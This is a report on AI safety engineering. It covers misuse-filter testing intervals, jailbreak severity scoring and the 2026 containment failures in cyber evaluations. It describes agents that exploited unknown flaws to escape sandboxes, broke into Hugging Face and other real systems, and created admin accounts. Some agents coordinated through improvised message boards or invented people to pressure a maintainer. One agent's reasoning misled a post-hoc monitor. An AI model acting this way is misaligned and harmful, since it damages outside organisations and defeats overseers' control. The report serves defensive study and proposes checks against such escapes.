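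The comparison with aircraft is limited because nobody can calculate from a model's training data which requests it will refuse, the way engineers can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear. Testing therefore has to provide more of the evidence for AI than for aircraft, however carefully the developer makes its earlier decisions. The York researchers partly agree, and expect many quantitative methods, including mathematical proofs about software, to work poorly for general-purpose models.

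They also criticise how some AI safety cases are put together. A proper case includes an argument for why the evidence supports each claim. Their example, from a case about cyberattacks, omits this argument. The misuse example has the same fault in places. For instance, it supports its claim that the harmful requests are representative only with the phrase "expert assessment". A reviewer would need to know who the experts were, what they compared the requests with, and where they disagreed.

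Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases can make people reason worse and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. The York researchers reply that building a good safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They share the worry about "paper safety", where a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. Their example covers misuse and deception by a model, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. They cite published research in place of the test results that a real case would need from a particular system, so the example shows how to lay out an argument but not whether any model would pass.

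OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for reinforcement learning runs would extend the process back into training. To fully answer the York objection, the documentation would also have to cover earlier choices, such as which data to leave out, and developers would have to write it while they could still change those choices.

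## Repeating the checks over time

A misuse filter that passed every test before release can stop working later without anyone noticing. In an essay published by MIRI, a former refinery engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until he needs it. Failures in misuse filters tend to be hidden, because nearly all users ask harmless questions and get the same answers whether the filter is on or off.

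Model updates can cause such failures. Engineers might tune a filter to one model's answers, then replace the model with one that words its answers differently or can use a new tool. The old test results then no longer apply, even though the filter has not changed.

Companies also change the safeguards themselves, sometimes within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that, without notifying the user, limited the model's help with developing frontier language models. Two days later, after an outcry, the company said it would make the safeguard visible, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust. A test of the hidden version would therefore have been weak evidence about the visible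 one.

A filter can also become less effective without being changed, when someone invents a new way to disguise harmful content. And a company may not be monitoring where the failure occurs. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Repairs can hide failures too. The engineer warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may also make it better at deceiving. A filter can have a milder version of this problem if engineers train it on the prompts that got through and then retest it with the same prompts. It may pass because it has learned those prompts, but still miss reworded versions of them.

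### How often to test

Engineers at chemical plants look for hidden failures with proof tests, in which they operate a safeguard to see whether it still works. The interval between tests limits how long a fault can go unnoticed.

Suppose a barrier fails silently at a constant rate of *r* times a year. Engineers test it every *T* years and repair any fault at once. At a time *t* after the last test, the chance that the barrier has failed is 1 − e^(−*rt*), which is close to *rt* when *rt* is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after a test to about *rT* just before the next one, so its average is half of *rT*:

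average unavailability ≈ (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *rt* d*t* = *rT*/2

The next table uses an invented failure rate of 0.5 a year, or one failure every two years. Some of the tests find only some of the faults, and a full inspection once a year finds the rest. In those cases, each group of faults has its own interval between checks, and the total is the sum of the two results.

| Testing routine (illustrative) | Calculation | Average unavailability | Days a year without the barrier |
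|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2 | 25% | 91 |
| Full test every month | 0.5 × 1/12 ÷ 2 | 2.1% | 8 |
| Monthly test that finds 80% of faults, full inspection every year | 0.4 × 1/12 ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 | 6.7% | 24 |
| Weekly test that finds 80% of faults, full inspection every year | 0.4 × 1/52 ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 | 5.4% | 20 |
| Monthly test that finds 95% of faults, full inspection every year | 0.475 × 1/12 ÷ 2 + 0.025 × 1 ÷ 2 | 3.2% | 12 |

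The approximation is slightly too high for long intervals. The exact figure for yearly tests is about 21%.

Once a test runs monthly, making it more thorough helps more than making it more frequent. The faults that a partial test misses account for 5 of the 6.7 percentage points, and weekly testing would still miss them. For example, engineers who send standard harmful requests through a company's main app every month would discover that someone had switched off a filter, but not that a file-upload feature bypasses it. A yearly inspection could find that feature by tracing every route a request can take to the model.

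Downtime adds to the filter's ordinary errors. A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests when it works, and is down 2.1% of the time, has a probability of failure on demand of about 3%. With yearly tests, that probability would be about 26%, nearly all of it from downtime, which an accuracy test on a working filter would not detect.

The formula also leaves out repair time. If each repair takes two weeks and the service keeps running, repairs add 0.5 × 2/52, or about 1.9 percentage points, to the safeguard's downtime. This would nearly double the downtime under monthly tests, so a company needs a rule for what happens to the service during repairs.

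When a company relies on two barriers, testing them at different times reduces how often both are down. If engineers test both on the same day each year, both are most likely to be down in the weeks before the next test. Even if the barriers fail independently, both are down (*rT*)²/3 of the time, or about 8%. If engineers test them six months apart, the figure falls to 5(*rT*)²/24, or about 5%, with the same number of tests.

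### Where attackers break the formula

The formula works for attempts that arrive at random times, but attackers look for gaps and tell others about them. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year and the filter is down 2.1% of the time. If the attempts arrive at random, about two of them go unfiltered. That number rises to about 21 if word spreads and attempts become ten times as frequent while the filter is down.

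The failure rate isn't constant either, and may jump when a company releases a famous model that thousands of people want to break.

Unknown jailbreaks don't fit the formula, which is meant for things that work until they break, such as pumps. A filter that can't recognise some kinds of disguised request has had that weakness from the start. The weakness becomes dangerous when an attacker finds it, and a yearly inspection may miss it as easily as a monthly test does. A developer can use the formula to schedule checks for ordinary faults, such as a disabled filter, an unprotected product or an exception that nobody cancelled. To deal with new attacks, the developer needs people who keep looking for them and a quick way to hear about those that others find.

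### A routine of checks

The table applies this to the biology classifier from the earlier sample register. The times are again illustrative.

| Check | When | What staff do | If the check fails or is overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Continuously | Confirm that every request has a recorded classifier decision; send planted harmful requests through each product | The product goes offline until engineers restore the classifier |
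| Scheduled tests | Every month, with a full inspection every year | Measure misses and false alarms on fresh requests; let skilled testers attack the whole service | After a week's grace, only vetted users can get detailed biology answers |
| Tests after a change | Before the change reaches users | Repeat the relevant tests on the exact model and classifier that will go live | The company doesn't release the change |
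| Tests after an incident | Within a day of a credible report | Reproduce the bypass, try variations and search the logs for earlier use | The company restricts the affected topic until the repair passes |

A change in an indicator can have more than one cause. If blocked requests fall by half, the classifier may have failed, or attackers may have given up. Planted requests are less ambiguous because staff know what should happen to them. But they cover only the routes and disguises that staff have thought of, so the routine still needs people trying to break the service.

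In process engineering, reviewing a change before making it is called management of change. Someone describes the change and identifies the safeguards it could affect, staff repeat the relevant tests, and a person with the authority to refuse decides whether to go ahead. Small changes need this review as much as new models do. An engineer can adjust a filter's sensitivity in a minute, and that could invalidate the results of months of red teaming. An urgent repair may have to go live before all the tests are complete, but the remaining tests should then have a deadline.

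A company needs to decide beforehand how it will respond to incidents. The public history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan for dealing with jailbreaks. Under that plan, when monitoring or a bug bounty revealed a new technique, engineers would retrain the classifiers and test them against it. If they couldn't fix the flaw at once, they could change the model's instructions as a stopgap, and human reviewers would handle doubtful cases.

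The same history shows why a routine needs a rule for overdue checks. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It explained that the delay had allowed better testing, judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, since a thorough test can be worth more than a frequent one, and three days matter little. But a deadline puts little pressure on a company that can extend it after missing it. A better rule would specify in advance who can grant an extension, how long it can last, and what the company must restrict once it runs out.

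### Dynamic safety cases

A failed check should also change the company's view of whether the model is safe enough. With an ordinary safety case, that happens only if someone remembers to reopen the document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for further research on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment.

Researchers proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in the same year. The developer links each important claim in the safety case to a measurement with a set limit. When the measurement crosses that limit, software flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. A named person then has to repair the safeguard, revise the argument or restrict the model.

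In the last section's misuse example, the estimated harm stayed below the developer's threshold only because attackers needed time to replace banned accounts. In a dynamic case, the developer would keep measuring that time and would see that the argument for release had failed as soon as the time became too short. With a fixed document, the developer wouldn't find this out until the next review.

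Part of this idea has since become policy. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies to record the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold and to update their report if one of those conditions occurs. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and has sections on updating reports and monitoring after release.

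But a written list of conditions is useful only if someone is watching for them. Neither the Code nor OpenAI's governance framework requires a company to connect each claim to a live measurement, and some claims would be hard to connect. A company can count jailbreak reports every hour, but it can't measure whether its experts have overlooked a path to harm. A dynamic case could even create false confidence if its dashboard shows no problems because the weakest assumptions aren't monitored.

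### Intervals and triggers in current policies

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. The table compares the Code's timetable with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Policy | Regular reviews | Events that prompt an extra review | Rule for changes |
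|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions; assessment of the company's framework every 12 months | Changes in a model's abilities, tools or uses; serious incidents and near misses, including those of similar models; evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate | The company completes a full risk assessment before a deliberate change to a model reaches the market |
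| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Decision every six months on whether to update the report; assessment of the framework at least every 12 months | Further training that changes abilities; riskier uses; serious incidents | OpenAI updates the report "as appropriate" after an assessment, with no stated deadline |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk Report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, within 30 days of that finding | Anthropic keeps to the safeguards it has described, or tracks noteworthy changes and generally reports them in a later Risk Report |

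The Code is the strictest of the three about changes, because the company has to finish its assessment before making one. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that loosens a separate filter without changing the model. Under Anthropic's policy, outsiders might learn of a weakened safeguard only months later. The policy calls for a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk, but it is more lenient about temporary changes, even though a temporary gap is enough for an attacker.

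Most of these events concern models that become more capable or are put to new uses. Anthropic does not list a new jailbreak as a reason for an extra analysis. The Code is better on this point because it lists safeguards that have become "materially less effective" as a reason to reassess the whole framework. Under the Code, companies should also run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, such as after a certain time or amount of training. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run such tests.

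A company that reviews its safeguards only after a known change will miss hidden failures. This is a reason to review on a fixed schedule too, though companies can fairly object that fixed reports take safety engineers away from safety work and that updates should follow real changes in risk. Six-monthly reviews would still be a poor substitute for testing. If they were the only check on the invented barrier, it would be down about 12.5% of the time.

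The annual assessment also covers only some of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced the current rewrite 16 months later, after the Hugging Face breach.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

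In a narrower finding, researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, after the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the department relied on national security export controls. The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

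Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

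On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The 99% figure is the rate at which the classifier blocks one known technique, not attacks in general. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials. By the rule in the last section, testers would need about 300 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident that the block rate is above 99%. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

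Since the repair, the new classifier has flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Users had already complained at Fable's first release that it was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The restrictiveness was partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made Fable's margin much larger than any earlier model's. A small bypass then tends to reach only the harmless requests in the margin. But a wider margin also makes the model refuse more legitimate security work, and outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile without a published false-alarm rate.

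### Did a narrow jailbreak justify withdrawal?

The government has explained little of its reasoning publicly. Anthropic says the letter it received did not detail the security concern. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, described reports that the jailbreak had given access to Mythos in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China gaining access to the model.

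There is still a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic itself claims that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and the public version differs from it mainly in its safeguards. A bypass within three days of release, after thousands of hours of testing, is some evidence that those safeguards were weaker than they looked. A suspension is also reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid.

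Anthropic replied that the bypass had given users nothing they couldn't get from other models. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so one such finding should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Applying that standard generally, it said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

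On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this bypass. If anyone could get the same help from a smaller model, withdrawing Fable did little to stop an attacker. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and the government may have known things it did not publish.

The two sides also hadn't agreed beforehand on a less drastic option. While it retrained the classifier, Anthropic could have accepted requests to search code for vulnerabilities only from vetted users, or sent those requests to Opus 4.8. If a safeguard register had included such an option, and the government had known about it before the release, the model might have stayed available for everything else.

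### Grading jailbreaks

To make such decisions easier, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Software security already has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond their existing tools, and helps experts as well as novices |
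| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

Anthropic published a fuller draft after Fable's return. Assessors add up the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

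Discretion to raise a score matters because adding the criteria together can understate a rare but dangerous finding. For example, a technique that gives experts powerful help scores low for discoverability if it took months to develop and remains secret. A leak could immediately raise its score by a lot, so assessors would need to watch for leaks and grade the technique again if one occurs.

A jailbreak's severity also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, this would have been severe, because the example supposes that no other tool could find the flaw then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour is rated CJS-0. Rating severity this way is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but a moving baseline can hide a rise in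 overall risk.

The draft gives less detail on what a company must do at each level. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe level, and is creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. It has not set deadlines for the lower levels, or said when a jailbreak should lead to restrictions or withdrawal. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that questions remained about how to assess future jailbreaks.

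The scale measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, so a harmless demonstration can score low and still expose a classifier fault that could let a more dangerous request through. The team that owns the safeguard should record the low-scoring jailbreak as a failed test and try variations of the technique before deciding that nothing needs fixing.

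## Verifying containment during training and testing

Developers usually run public models behind filters, but they have to switch some of them off to measure how well a model can hack, and they often train models without filters too. In both cases they depend on containment, the measures that keep a model from acting on systems outside its permitted environment. Containment failed repeatedly in 2026, often during tests of how dangerous the models were. Training and capability testing are therefore high-risk tasks even if the developer never releases the model.

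### A bow-tie for containment

The hazard is the agent's ability to break into computers. The top event is the agent acting on a system outside its permitted environment, for example by logging in to another company's server. This could happen if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, or if the agent finds an unknown flaw in the software that confines it. The testers might also allow internet access to make a test realistic, and the agent might use it in a way they didn't foresee.

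Network isolation, the main preventive barrier, limits the environment's connections to the few systems the task needs. Limited credentials help if isolation fails, because an agent without working passwords or access keys can do less. Monitoring is preventive if it blocks an action before it takes effect. If it only alerts a person afterwards, it belongs on the right side of the diagram, with human shutdown and notifying those affected so they can change their passwords and look for damage.

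Scope instructions tell the agent which systems it may attack and which it must leave alone. They fail the barrier test because they work only if the agent follows them, but they can greatly reduce the number of out-of-scope attacks the other barriers have to stop. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI replaced the plainer prompts it uses in research with the instructions and software of Codex, its coding tool. This could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the test to less than 1% of its earlier level.

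The task also affects how often an agent tests the barriers. In ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the July incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Removing impossible tasks would reduce escape attempts on every path.

### What failed in 2026

The table compares four cases for which the companies or testers have published a timeline.

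| Case | What the testers relied on | What failed | How they found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No direct internet access, and an internal service for installing software | Unknown flaws in that service | A security alert, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | 12 days after the agents got online on 8 July |
| Anthropic's models in tests built by a contractor | An environment that Anthropic believed was sealed | The connection was open | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, and about seven for a fourth |
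| UK AI Security Institute | Limits on which networks the agents could attack, with internet access on by choice | Agents acted outside the limits, and no monitor was watching live | General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's September training run | Tighter isolation and an automatic stop | A gap in the network restrictions, then the automatic stop | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes to the alert, then more than two hours to stop the run |

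An internal research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The sandbox was not completely cut off because the agents could install software through an internal service, an outside researcher told CNN (Gold, *What went wrong*, 2026). Agents found flaws in the service that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and used them to get online. They then found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and broke into the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for material related to their tasks.

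OpenAI had several warnings before this. On 26 May agents used the same service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed one of the agents doing something it shouldn't have been able to do. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents overloaded the service, responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

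Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In June, monitoring identified the right evaluation, but the company had no effective rule requiring staff to stop it. Incident response leaders also didn't realise at the time that agents were exchanging messages, or why that mattered.

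The shutdown was still under way nine days after OpenAI learned that its agents were involved in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' involvement on 20 July. Responders stopped the evaluations and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but they found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July.

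### An open connection at a contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information.

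Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, had built the exercises. Anthropic thought the environment was isolated, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet. The prompts made this worse by stating that the model had no internet access and by setting no limits on where it could look for the hidden information.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

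A later assessment by Anthropic found that the model may have stopped by luck in that last case. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. They also gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it wasn't in a simulation, and its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models wrote that everything was simulated. It now thinks those statements didn't justify such strong claims about what the models believed.

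Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August, after noticing another set of transcripts with internet access while preparing material for METR. The company then ran automated filters on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filters flagged, but found no other case of similar severity. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since the company started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the incidents either.

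The same contractor's environment also caused failures at other companies. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website that shared a fictional target's name (OpenAI, 2026). It also reported related incidents involving other AI companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models caused breaches in recent months. A developer that checks only its own sandboxes could miss such failures.

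### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, so there was no network isolation that could fail. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools, and that the testers wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. The testers had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. They ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs.

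Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for others, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

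In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure a real maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. These flaws only partly explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

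AISI's staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now wants testers to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

### OpenAI's September training run

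OpenAI's repairs did not prevent all unauthorised internet access. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, the September case was the first such access the company had reported since it announced new protections on 18 August. On 20 September, a research model being trained on search tasks reached an outside chatbot through a network service that the environment needed for other purposes. It sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

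Monitoring was much faster than in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until engineers ended it manually.

Under OpenAI's August plan, teams are expected to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. If that rule applied to the September alert, the response took two and a half hours, several times as long as the plan allowed. The queries were trivial, but an agent with a more harmful aim would have had the same amount of time.

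Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

### Telling the people affected

Notifying an affected organisation is most useful in the first hours and days, while a stolen credential still works. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day it found the credentials its agents had taken, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations three days after identifying all three incidents.

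Other notices came much later. OpenAI's agents breached a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and accessed both public and non-public files. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. An earlier warning would have helped the agency investigate.

In another case, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the details before OpenAI did. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. A register entry on notifying affected outsiders could set a deadline that starts when staff first suspect harm,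 so that a long investigation doesn't delay the first warning.

### Checks before each run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should verify the sandbox before every evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses, and confirm that each task has a solution. The routine below builds on those practices and adds drills. Its time limits are illustrative.

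| Check | What staff do | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from inside | Run a program that tries to reach outside addresses, both directly and through each support service | Every attempt fails |
| Isolation from outside | Watch the network boundary during those attempts, using equipment that the environment can't alter | The boundary blocks and records each attempt, and no unexpected traffic appears |
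| Escape attempt | Have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and inside a second sandbox | The model finds none in the time allowed |
| Credentials | List every password and key the agent could reach, and try each one elsewhere | None works outside the task or in another run |
| Task and instructions | Solve the task by the intended route, and look up the names of fictional targets | A solution exists within scope, no name belongs to a real organisation, and the prompt states the limits |
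| Alarm drill | Make a forbidden but harmless connection without warning the staff on duty | Someone with authority to stop the run responds within 15 minutes |
| Shutdown drill | Stop a trial run automatically, then stop another by hand | Every process ends within five minutes, including any that the agent started elsewhere |
| Contractor's configuration | Repeat the checks on the contractor's machines | They pass the same tests as the developer's own |

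Checks inside and outside the environment catch different mistakes. A program inside the environment can test only the routes its developers thought of, while equipment at the boundary may record traffic on a route they overlooked. But the boundary equipment will miss traffic if someone has connected the environment to a second network that bypasses it.

Running a program that tries to reach an outside address is a far more efficient test of containment than running the agent and watching what it does. Harmful break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100 trial runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one. The rate must have been higher in the environments that were open, but the program would probably have revealed the open connection on its first attempt.

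Prompts need checking because a false statement about the environment can mislead the agent. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the first wording still applies, but the agent might take the second as evidence that real systems are part of the exercise.

A shutdown drill should include a method that doesn't depend on the software the agent is using. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that companies should be able to turn off a model's network access manually. She also suggested that risky tests might require engineers to travel to a data centre and connect to the network there. This would be slow and costly for everyday training, but may be worth it for a few of the most dangerous tests.

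### What the checks would have missed

The checks would very likely have caught the open connections at Irregular, and a shutdown drill could have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop. The checks might also have found the September gap, but only if someone had listed that network service as a route to test.

Checks before the run would have been less reliable against the Hugging Face attack. The agents used previously unknown flaws, which they found over many long runs, so a supervised escape attempt of a few hours could easily have found nothing. A check before the run also can't make staff act on an alert during it. After 5 July, the safer response would have been to remove the software service from the agents' environment until OpenAI could replace it, as the company did on 20 July.

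A long training run needs repeated checks, because some dangers develop after the initial one. When OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply.

AISI's test would have passed an isolation check because its internet connection was intentional. The failure could only have been prevented by deciding whether the test needed open internet access. Testing the models' behaviour beforehand also has limits. Anthropic's audits had not predicted anything as severe as the incidents. When Anthropic later replicated one scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30%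 of the time, which is still much too often for a developer to rely on the model's restraint.

A monitor can repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the incident transcripts. Those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. An alarm drill should therefore include a harmful action with a plausible but false explanation, and at least one monitor should judge network traffic without reading what the agent wrote.

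OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company improved its methods knowing what the agents had done, so this is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident. The quick alert in September gives the claim some support.

### Pauses and repairs

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added more layers. A new classifier blocks suspected escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments. A review of recent tests found no escapes from Anthropic's own sandboxes, although models had made use of several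 configuration errors.

The company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had to adapt the classifier for training, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

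Repairing the training tasks may reduce the number of escape attempts. During a month-long freeze that spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Researchers later trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before that training and several public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause the behaviour, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents.

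OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and paused some other training for two weeks. It then narrowed network access across its research systems and required high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. Two independent sets of network controls now apply to that code. OpenAI also began building a tool to stop all evaluations of a given type across the company, and automated agents that continuously attack its defences.

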